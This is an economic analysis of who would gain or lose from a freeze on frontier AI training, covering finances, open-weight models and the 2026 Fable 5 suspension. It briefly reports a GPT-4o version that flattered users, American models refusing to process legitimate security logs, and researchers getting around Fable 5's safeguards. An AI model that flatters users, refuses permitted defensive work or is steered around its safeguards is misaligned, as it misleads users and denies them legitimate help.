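The best-known argument for lasting dominance in AI is based on the data feedback loop. A better model attracts more users, and the company trains on their conversations and corrections to improve the model further. Corrigan thinks such loops can give early leaders a major advantage.

Other researchers are less convinced. Azoulay and colleagues include the loop among their complementary assets but think it is probably too early to say that it will favor firms with more users. Goldstein and Salib call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant". They argue that models now improve largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which requires well-designed problems more than a record of millions of chats. They add that too much training on users' preferences can do harm, citing the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users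 instead of helping them. But they allow that user data might matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

Whichever side is right, a stop order would break the loop at its last step, because firms could no longer use the data to train a better frontier model. A company could still study where its customers get stuck and improve the instructions, search tools and interface around the model. If the rule allowed small adjustments to existing models, the company could also use the data to tune them for particular jobs. And it could save the data until the freeze ended, although a year-old record of how people used an old model may not be very useful by then.

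A ceiling would temporarily reverse the leader's usual advantage from usage data. A follower could still train on its users' data until it reached the permitted level, while the leader, already at that level, could not train on its much larger collection. Of the leader's assets, usage data would therefore lose the most value in a freeze.

### Moving chips from training to serving

A freeze would help leading firms most directly by freeing computing capacity to serve customers. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. Moving half of that development capacity to inference would roughly triple the company's capacity to serve customers, and moving all of it would increase that capacity about fivefold. Both figures assume that the chips do either job equally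 well, but some would suit inference poorly, and safety research and other permitted work would need a share of the capacity.

A company with more inference capacity could win customers by raising usage limits on its best model, answering faster, or offering the model in places where it had been too scarce to sell. It could also let the model work longer on each hard problem, which often gives a better answer, so the product could keep improving without new weights. Capacity was short before any freeze. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

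Followers could also move training chips to inference, but they would have fewer to move. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 10, and each uses a fifth for inference. Under a stop order, the leader could add up to 80 units of inference and the follower up to 8. A ceiling would make the difference larger at first, because the follower would need its 8 units for training to catch up, while the leader's 80 would already be free. A new entrant would have no model of its own to run on its chips, though it could run an open-weight model or rent the chips out.

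Extra capacity helps the leading firms only if customers buy it. Business spending on AI rose just 1.65% in October, Kharazian found, so the leaders might have to cut prices to fill five times the capacity. They would have a strong reason to fill it. Anthropic, for example, must pay much of the money it has committed to the cloud even if its customers use little computing, Kahn reported. Most of the money is due to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which would still collect their payments during a freeze.

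### When the supplier is also a competitor

Leading firms could also use that capacity for their own applications, many of which compete with products from startups that buy access to their models. Those startups can lose that access. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe how Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf from its Claude models in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival might soon own.

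Short of that, a supplier can charge a startup more than it effectively charges its own product, give the startup slower service, or keep its best model for its own product for a few months. It can also see which uses of its model are growing and copy the startup's product. Corrigan adds bundling, in which the supplier sells its model and its other products together so that customers have little reason to look elsewhere.

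In coding, the largest market for AI applications, the AI labs already have most of the sales. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. This implies that the labs' share rose from a little over a fifth to about 70%. Most of that rise may reflect good products, and the independents did nearly triple their sales. But independents may not stay independent for long. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler called Cursor the leading independent coding company, and it let its users choose among many companies' models. SpaceX has since bought it and now has a reason to steer those users towards Grok.

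A startup's best defense against bad treatment by its model supplier today is that it can switch to a rival or wait a few months for a follower to reach the same level. Under a stop order, followers could not catch up, and the startup could switch only to the few firms that already had a frontier model, most of which sell competing applications. It could use an open-weight model instead, but in a market like coding, where customers notice quality, even a three-month lag could lose it sales. Under a ceiling, the danger would fade as followers caught up and became alternative suppliers.

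A freeze would also give the leading firms more reason to favor their own products. Without improved models to sell, they would have to look for growth in applications. But a company with idle chips and large bills can't easily afford to turn customers away. It might well keep supplying most startups and cut off only those that threatened its most valuable products.

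## What a freeze would do to costs, prices and profits

A training freeze would let leading firms stop paying for much of their most expensive work. If their customers stayed and prices held, the savings would become profit. But they have already agreed to pay for a lot of computing power, and they might have to cut prices once their models stopped improving.

### Why two rivals might both want to stop

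Imagine two AI companies that split a market evenly. Each has $10 billion in annual revenue and spends $6 billion of it on training. If they have no other costs, each makes a profit of $4 billion. If both stop training, neither model falls behind the other, customers have no new reason to switch, and each company's profit rises to $10 billion. If only one stops, it loses $8 billion of sales to its rival and its profit falls to $2 billion. The rival then has $18 billion in revenue, spends $6 billion on training and makes a profit of $12 billion.

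| | B trains | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | A makes 4, B makes 4 | A makes 12, B makes 2 |
| **A stops** | A makes 2, B makes 12 | A makes 10, B makes 10 |

Whatever B does, A makes $2 billion more by training. B faces the same choice, so both train and make $4 billion each, although each would make $10 billion if neither trained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop won't get the companies out of it, because each does better by breaking the promise. In this example, a law that fines a company more than $2 billion for training makes stopping the better choice for both, even if neither cares about safety.

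The example assumes that sales don't fall. Some customers might spend less if they no longer expected better models, but each company's profit would still rise as long as it lost less in sales than the $6 billion it saved. A competitor outside the law's reach could reduce sales by more. If a foreign developer kept training and took $7 billion of sales from each company, each would make $3 billion, less than before the freeze.

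### A race to release

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Kaplan said that pausing "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a mathematical model of two companies racing to release AI systems.

In Qi's model, two identical companies start work at the same moment, and each chooses when to release its product. The product improves with time, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The first company to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split it evenly. Companies value later profits less, at a discount rate r, so a company that releases at time t makes

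profit = e^(−rt) × (value to customers of a product released at t) × (market share)

A company without a rival would wait to release until the gain from a little more work no longer made up for the delay. A company with a rival risks losing the larger share of the market if it waits that long, because the other may release slightly sooner. Each tries to release just before the other, and both release too early. In Qi's numerical example, where the first company to release gets 70% of the market, they release after 0.38 units of time, while a company without a rival would wait 2.40.

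If both companies can bind themselves to the later date, both make more money. In Qi's equilibrium, a company at the early date is indifferent between 70% of the market with an early product and 30% with a mature one, so the mature product must be worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much after discounting. Qi has the companies split the market evenly whether they both release early or both wait, so waiting together multiplies each one's profit by about 2.3. In the more usual version of such games, where one company releases early and the other follows later, waiting together raises profits by two thirds. The temptation to cheat is also large, because a company that released just before the agreed date would get 70% of the market instead of 50%.

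The companies in Qi's model gain by selling a better product, while those in the two-company example gain by spending less. Qi leaves out training costs and lets development continue during the wait. The model therefore supports the idea that rivals can profit from a binding agreement to hold back, but the 2.3 figure doesn't apply to a freeze that stops the product from improving.

If companies had to wait a fixed time between finishing a model and releasing it, they would finish the same models at the same time, release them later and make slightly less money. The wait reduces the rewards for going first and for going second by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one is more attractive. Qi also argues that the wait would backfire because companies would finish earlier, with worse models, to keep the same release date, but the proof doesn't support this.

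### Quotas, taxes and scarcity profits

Economists have long known that companies can profit from a rule that restrains all of them. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why polluting industries might prefer quotas to taxes. Suppose an industry sells 100 million units a year at $10 each, which just covers its costs. The government wants to cut output to 80 million, and at that level buyers will pay $13. A tax of $3 a unit would achieve the cut, and the government would collect $240 million. A quota that divided the 80 million units among the existing companies would also raise the price to $13, but the companies would keep the $240 million, just as if they had formed a cartel, provided that newcomers stayed out.

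A stop order would keep newcomers out too, but otherwise the analogy is poor. A quota limits how much an industry sells, while a training freeze limits how good new models can be. AI companies could still sell as much as their chips could produce, and would probably sell more by moving training chips to inference, so a general rise in prices is unlikely. But a stop order, unlike a ceiling, keeps models as good as the leader's scarce, so the leader can charge extra for its model. The gain in the two-company example doesn't depend on scarcity, because it comes entirely from lower spending.

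A tax high enough to stop all training would raise no money, so companies would do as well under it as under a ban. Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between taxes and caps matters more for pacing. If a rule capped training at $3 billion for each company in the example, each would save $3 billion. If a tax led them to make the same cut, they would owe tax on the $3 billion they still spent. A leading firm that expects some form of pacing therefore has a financial reason to ask for a cap rather than a tax.

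### What OpenAI and Anthropic could save

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, and it would have had to cut them by about 52% to break even without losing revenue. The adjusted figures leave out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Including it raises the loss to $13.5 billion and the necessary cut to about 57%.

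OpenAI's 2025 accounts are the best guide to how much it spends on training and research. Research and development cost $19.18 billion that year, according to RTTNews, or 56% of total costs, which VKTR put at $34 billion. If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI could have come close to breaking even by cutting all its research and development.

A training freeze wouldn't cut all of OpenAI's research spending, because the company would still pay researchers and presumably keep working on safety and its products. RTTNews reported that more than $10 billion of the 2025 research bill was for services from Microsoft, presumably mostly computing. That was nearly 30% of OpenAI's total costs. If a freeze had saved the same share in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's loss would have roughly halved, to about $6.6 billion.

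OpenAI can afford to keep losing money for some time because its operating losses exceed the cash it burns. In the first quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but burned only $3.7 billion in cash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the time.

Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to making a profit while it continues to train. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). With third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, it could have broken even by cutting costs by just over 3%. It doesn't seem to skimp on development, since the $9.7 billion that Kahn reported for developing future models in the first half of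 the year was about 57% of its operating costs. OpenAI's 56% share includes its researchers' pay, which Anthropic's figure does not, so Anthropic's comparable share is probably higher. The main difference between the two companies is that Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs.

A freeze could therefore raise Anthropic's profits quickly. Its third-quarter loss reflected the $5 billion spent on short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. During a freeze, it could serve customers with its training chips and stop renting the short-term ones. Without that $5 billion cost, it would have made a profit of about $4.4 billion. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, it had already told investors to expect its first profitable quarter, according to R&D World. A freeze that did not reduce sales would have added to that profit.

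Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, and OpenAI's was −109%. Dina noted that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. The gap is very wide even allowing for this difference in accounting.

### Computing bills that continue during a freeze

A company that stops training saves little if it must keep paying for the computers. In the example, each company spends $6 billion on training. Suppose $5 billion of that is computer rent owed under a long contract. If both companies stop training, each saves only $1 billion, and its profit rises from $4 billion to $5 billion. A fall in sales of more than $1 billion would then leave it worse off.

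Anthropic has spending commitments of roughly $900 billion over about two decades. The $70.7 billion due within twelve months is more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace, so if a freeze stopped sales from growing, these bills alone would use up all its revenue. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimated that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on compute. However, Mowshowitz put its reserve at $131 billion before the stock market listing, so a year's freeze would be unlikely to bankrupt it.

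Some contracts are easier to leave. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a cancellable agreement with SpaceX that runs through May 2029 and costs $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. A lab could also rent its spare chips to others, but in a general freeze many labs would have spare chips at the same time, so rents would probably fall.

Debt causes similar trouble, because interest is due whether or not the borrower is training models. Specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are especially exposed. CoreWeave, for example, borrows heavily to buy chips and relies on customers' payments to repay the loans. If AI labs cancelled their contracts or let them lapse during a freeze, CoreWeave would still owe its lenders.

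### Price cuts

AI companies were already cutting prices in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gave aggressive price cuts as one reason for OpenAI's recovery, and The Decoder described a price war with Anthropic and Chinese models. A freeze with a ceiling would probably increase the pressure on the leader to cut prices. Once several followers offered models as good as its own, it would have to match their prices or lose its most price-sensitive customers.

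OpenAI has little room to cut prices. Its gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder, so it spent about 61 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving customers. At that margin, $10 billion of revenue would leave $3.9 billion to pay for everything else. If OpenAI cut its prices by 20% and sold the same amount, its revenue would fall to $8 billion and the amount left over to $1.9 billion. It would have to sell about twice as much to get back to $3.9 billion.

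Idle chips would add to the downward pressure on prices. Once a company has paid for its chips, serving another customer costs little more than the electricity, so the company and its rivals would all be better off selling at a low price than leaving chips idle. A price cut would quickly affect Anthropic's revenue, because most of its customers' spending is tied to usage.

A stop order would do more to keep prices up, although the leading firms could still undercut one another. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) also finds, in a broader economic model of automation, that profits are larger when the AI market is concentrated and that competition reduces them.

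### Share prices that depend on growth

A freeze might raise a lab's profits and still make the company less valuable. The Straits Times reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a freeze let OpenAI keep 40 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, which would be a huge improvement, investors at the $1.25 trillion valuation would still be paying more than 60 times its annual profit. Investors pay so much because they expect the company to become far larger, and a long freeze would give them reason to doubt that.

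Investors in Anthropic are betting specifically on better AI. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A freeze would also hold back those rivals, so Anthropic might keep its market position, but in a market that grew much less than its investors had hoped.

A falling valuation would also affect how OpenAI pays its staff and raises money. It paid employees $2.6 billion in shares in a single quarter, and if those shares lost much of their value, it might need to offer more cash to keep its researchers. It has put off a stock market listing until 2027 and is still raising private money. At a lower valuation, it would have to sell a larger part of the company to raise the same amount.

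### Cloud owners, chip makers and the stock market

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have less to fear, because they make most of their money from advertising, software, shopping and cloud services. They could also save a great deal by building fewer data centers. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria said that if AI progress slowed, such companies would "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's pullback from building warehouses after the pandemic, when it kept using the ones it had and its cash flow surged.

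Cloud providers would also lose new business, because labs with idle chips would have little reason to sign new contracts. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would lose money on their stakes in AI labs if the labs' valuations fell. Chip makers would have the least protection, since they depend on customers buying more chips.

Share prices gave some support to this view on Monday, September 14, 2026. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other AI leaders had quickly backed him. The table combines Roytburg's prices from Monday morning with the falls that The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported after the day's trading.

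| Company | Main role in AI | Change in share price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Leading firm and cloud owner | Up almost 2% | Roytburg |
| Microsoft | Cloud owner | Up 1.6% | Roytburg |
| Meta | AI developer and social media company | Up about 1.4% | Roytburg |
| Amazon | Cloud owner | Down about 1.6% | Roytburg |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | Down 3.3% | The News International |
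| AMD | Chip designer | Down 4% | The News International |
| ASML | Maker of chip-making machines | Down 6% | The News International |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | Down 13% | The News International |

Other news also moved markets that day. Roytburg mentioned oil above $108 a barrel, a ten-year US government bond yield of 5% and fears of another interest rate rise. Those would normally hurt most technology shares, so they don't easily explain why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell. But this was one day of trading, and nobody appears to have separated the effect of Amodei's essay from everything else.

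The price changes also reflect how likely investors thought a real slowdown was. Luria was skeptical, because the labs had not announced a moratorium on training, and President Trump rejected the safety concerns the same day. If the news had raised investors' estimate of the chance of a freeze by ten percentage points, and this alone had caused Nvidia's 3.3% fall, a rise from zero to certainty would imply a fall of about 33%. The true change is unknown, so the example shows only that a small price change after talk of a slowdown doesn't mean a binding freeze would have a small effect.

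Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. This expectation might explain part of Meta's rise, but it assumes that only the leaders would slow down.

Nvidia's much larger share-price fall in November is poor evidence about a freeze, because EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) linked it to the departure of the company's chief executive. The article put the fall at more than 29% since the end of October.

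Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in September, so no share price directly measured how investors expected a slowdown to affect either lab. The 13% fall in the shares of SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, suggests that investors expected a slowdown to hurt OpenAI, despite the money it would save on training. But SoftBank also controls the chip designer Arm, so SoftBank's shares might have fallen that day even without its investment in OpenAI.

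## What new entrants and open-weight developers would lose

A lab with paying customers can support itself with revenue from its existing models during a freeze, even if its investors are disappointed. A new entrant has little or no such revenue and must still pay salaries, rent and interest. Its investors funded it because it might one day train a competitive model, which it cannot do until the freeze ends.

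### Billions raised, little to sell

Safe Superintelligence, the startup of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is about the clearest example of a new entrant that would lose from a freeze. It has raised $7 billion, and in late August its first product was still only rumored, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Nvidia had bought a substantial stake in July, and that the startup said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. If a freeze had begun in July, the extra chips would have arrived in a year when the company couldn't train a competitive model on them.

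Reflection AI, based in New York, has got further. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has billion-dollar computing agreements and deals with several US government agencies. It unveiled Beam on October 5. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) identifies its target as a Chinese model from June, which was almost four months old by then. A freeze that began now would leave Reflection stuck with Beam, and one that began in the spring might have left it with nothing to release.

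Suppose an entrant has $2 billion in the bank, pays $50 million a month in salaries and other fixed costs, and needs $1.5 billion to train a model as good as the leader's. After a twelve-month stop order, it has no product and $1.4 billion left, which no longer covers the training run at its original cost. If the cost of training a model of a given quality kept halving every eight months, matching the leader's old model would now cost about $530 million, which the entrant could afford. But the leader could start training its next model the day the order ended.

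If the freeze has no known end date, a new entrant may struggle to raise more money, because it can't tell investors when it will have something to sell. Its researchers, who are its main asset, may also leave. A leading firm with cash could then hire them or buy the whole company cheaply.

A ceiling is much easier on an entrant because it limits how good competing models can get. Today, if a company waits eight months for training to become cheaper, the leading models improve in the meantime. Under a ceiling, the entrant in the example could wait eight months, spend $400 million on its monthly costs, save $750 million on training, and still have a model as good as the law allowed. But several other companies would have equally good models, so it couldn't expect to charge much for its own.

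If a freeze lets entrants catch up to the current frontier but not pass it, how much they lose depends on their plans. Reflection wants to build a good American open-weight model, and a ceiling at the current frontier leaves plenty of room for that. Safe Superintelligence's name suggests a goal far beyond that ceiling. If its investors are betting that it will overtake the leaders, permission to catch up is worth much less to them.

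### An open-weight developer depends on its next release

Open-weight developers already have models, but they earn less from them than closed labs do. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* explains why few American labs publish their best weights. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and keep the profit from serving it, and whoever builds a product on it keeps the profit from that. (Foundation Capital invests in startups that buy AI models, so it has an interest in cheap ones.)

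Open-weight developers depend heavily on new releases, and none leads the others for long. Tunguz, an investor who charts usage on the OpenRouter platform, found that each new release draws a surge of use. DeepSeek's early lead gave way to MiniMax and Kimi models in late 2025 and early 2026, and models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent later took the lead in turn. A freeze would end this rotation. The developer with the best open model when the freeze began would gain, much as a closed leader would, and the others would lose their chance to replace it.

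### Why a licence could stop a model that a freeze would allow

A stop order or ceiling restricts open and closed developers in the same way, at least on paper, but licensing may be harder on open-weight developers. If two equally capable models could both help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a cautious regulator might license the closed model and refuse the open-weight one. The closed developer can add a filter, watch for suspicious accounts, close them, and withdraw the model if all that fails. The open-weight developer can add a filter too, but users can remove it, and the developer can't see what they do next or take the model back. The regulator might even refuse an open-weight model that was much less capable than the closed ones already on sale.

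A company denied permission to publish its weights could still sell access to the model from its own servers. In July 2026, Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 about ten days before it released the weights, according to most of the detailed accounts compared in SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). But a company that could sell only hosted access would have to compete for those sales with OpenAI and Anthropic, with fewer chips and a weaker brand. Chinese developers would find this especially hard. Foundation Capital notes that procurement rules, regulation and distrust effectively shut them out of sales to large Western companies, and that open weights are one of their few routes to customers abroad.

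### What people could still do with the old weights

During a freeze, people who use open weights could still do a good deal with existing models. They could fine-tune a model by training it briefly on examples of a particular job, or compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3 has roughly 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fills the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At 4 bits, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on 18 chips, usually with some loss of quality. Hosting companies could compete on price to serve these modified models.

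Developers can specialise an existing open-weight model by training it further. Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained its SWE-2.1 coding model by reinforcement learning on top of one of Moonshot's open-weight models, according to a report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Reflection made such work easier on October 16 by publishing Beam's weights and the recipes for its post-training, the stages that follow pretraining (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

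A freeze might make some further training of open models illegal. Reinforcement learning can make a model considerably more capable, so a strict stop order would have to forbid the larger projects. Inspectors could check a few big labs for them, but thousands of companies hold copies of the open models, and many could run smaller projects unnoticed. Open models might then keep improving a little during a freeze while closed ones did not. The original developers would benefit from these improvements only if people published them.

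Cheap open models also matter to the startups that build on them. Foundation Capital compares a startup with a gross margin of 80% to one whose AI costs have cut its margin to 45%, leaving it far less to spend on engineers and sales staff. Under a stop order, such startups would keep their existing open models but lose the steady improvement that lets them move more of their work to cheap models each year.

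### The argument over open weights in July 2026

Kimi K3 made a long-running policy argument urgent. Moonshot said the model came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on some tests, and the White House accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it. Several researchers doubted that distillation alone could explain the result. US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

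On July 24, more than 25 technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter against restricting open weights, hosted by Microsoft. By August 3 it had over 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The letter first argues that open weights support competition, because companies that can't afford to train a frontier model can build on an open one, choose a cheaper model for easy jobs, and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but reply that closed models can also leak or fail, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

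Nvidia would benefit if he won the argument, since wider use of open models could increase its chip sales, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Fortune*. Foundation Capital argued that OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter, since the company had reportedly been lobbying against Chinese open models.

Amodei answered on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that barring American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or foreign armies. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

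The two sides disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's supporters have a good example from cybersecurity. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in that month, the American frontier models it tried refused to process logs containing real attack commands, so it ran the Chinese GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Amodei's main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses would take years. Each example is reasonable for its own field, but a regulator can't learn much from it about the other field. Amodei proposes testing each model for both kinds of danger before release.

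The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that restricting access achieves much. In *Model Panic* (2026), an essay for the institute, Dalton asks whether a restriction controls a dangerous capability or only one supplier of it. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations in April because it was so good at finding security flaws, but Dalton says similar capabilities were available elsewhere within weeks. This is a strong argument against permanent restrictions but a weaker one against temporary restrictions, because even a few weeks may let defenders repair the worst flaws first.

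How much open-weight developers would lose depends on what happens to models that fail the tests. Foundation Capital thinks Amodei's three measures together come close to a ban. Much would also depend on where the government set the threshold and whether it accepted safeguards that users could remove. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer, so these models may be able to pass. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm that assessed his proposals, found the cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favor large AI companies. Critics go further and accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its business.

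In 2024, when open models were much further behind, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration studied how open weights affect competition. It concluded in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that they were unlikely to change the market for advanced models much, because few companies could afford the computing power to train one. It expected a larger effect on applications built with models, where a startup using an open model would pay less to begin and wouldn't depend on a supplier that might cut it off. The agency also warned that many open models could make the market look more competitive than it was if a few companies still owned most of the chips.

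The finding about applications has held up well. The one about advanced models looks dated, because an open-weight model now trails the best closed one by only about three months, and Kimi K3 briefly led a popular ranking for front-end coding. But the firms that narrowed this gap were mostly Chinese, and an American freeze might not bind them.

### A freeze that binds only American firms

If the United States alone imposed a stop order, its leading firms could lose customers that a worldwide order would help them keep. At its former pace, Moonshot would close its three-month gap by March and be nine months ahead by the following December. It might well slow down without American models to learn from, and Amodei also argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But Chinese developers could win customers without taking the lead. GLM 5.2 came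 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost, according to Dalton. A customer who pays a leading American firm $1 million a year for a better model would have less and less reason to turn down the $200,000 alternative.

Many customers have already tried Chinese open-weight models. Foundation Capital reports that these models' share of the tokens American companies process through OpenRouter passed 60% in July 2026, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. The move towards cheaper Chinese models began before Kimi K3, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

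OpenRouter's own usage figures show that DeepSeek alone handled 31.8% of text requests in the week beginning November 2, against 19.3% for OpenAI and 5.8% for Anthropic. The platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. But writing and changing software is the largest category of spending on the platform, and Claude Opus 5.5 took more than twice as much of it as any Chinese model, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

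| Measure on OpenRouter, November 2026 | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens, counting only the nine most-used models | 53% (six models) | 9% (three models) | Yicai Global |
| Share of text requests | 47% (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Qwen and Tencent) | 25% (OpenAI and Anthropic only) | OpenRouter |
| Share of spending on software implementation | 10.1% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 22% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 陈 |

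These figures describe traffic on OpenRouter, not shares of the AI market. OpenRouter states that its token and request rankings measure neither users nor spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same job. Its data also leave out everything that doesn't pass through the platform, as Yicai Global points out. The missing activity includes ChatGPT and other consumer apps, direct sales by AI companies, and sales through the big clouds, where American firms are strong. The data also miss some use of Chinese models, because companies can run open models on their own machines. People who use a service for switching between models are probably quicker to switch than most.

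Even so, the gap between tokens and spending suggests that an American-only freeze would put American firms' better-paid work at risk. Customers already send much of their cheap, high-volume work to Chinese models and pay American firms for the harder jobs. A freeze would let Chinese developers improve at those harder jobs. Anthropic would be more exposed than Google, which also has income from its search engine and phones. American cloud companies could make up some of their losses by hosting the Chinese models.

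American open-weight developers might do worst. Reflection and Amazon offer their models as alternatives to Chinese ones, but both trail the best Chinese models. Z.ai already had a GLM 5.3 model on OpenRouter by the time Beam appeared. Under an American stop order, Beam would stay as it was while its Chinese rivals kept releasing new versions.

The closest precedent for a freeze began on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models and the company switched them off for everyone. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 the next day. It must have trained the model long before, so the timing was luck, but its founder took the opportunity to complain publicly about the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the department lifted the restrictions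 less than three weeks later.

The US government could try to protect American firms by banning Chinese models during a freeze. Leading firms would then keep more of their domestic customers, but startups would have to replace the Chinese models in their products with more expensive ones. Companies in other countries could still download the Chinese weights.

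## What earlier freezes did to market shares

No government has yet frozen the training of frontier models, so evidence about who would gain must come from partial stops in AI and from freezes in other industries. The AI cases all date from the summer of 2026. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models stopped sales but not training, and OpenAI's training pause applied only to itself, so none of these cases shows what happens when a whole industry has to stop training at once.

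### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. The government already had an informal say in who could use such models. In the spring, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to an earlier version of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release.

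On June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes new safeguards that also block harmless coding requests more often.

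Customers had started using Fable 5 quickly. Vercel runs a service that passes requests from business software to many companies' models. In Fable 5's first four days on the service, customers sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

Z.ai was the obvious beneficiary of the suspension. It gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Its shares rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on June 15 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). A week later the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion, or about US$128 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*).

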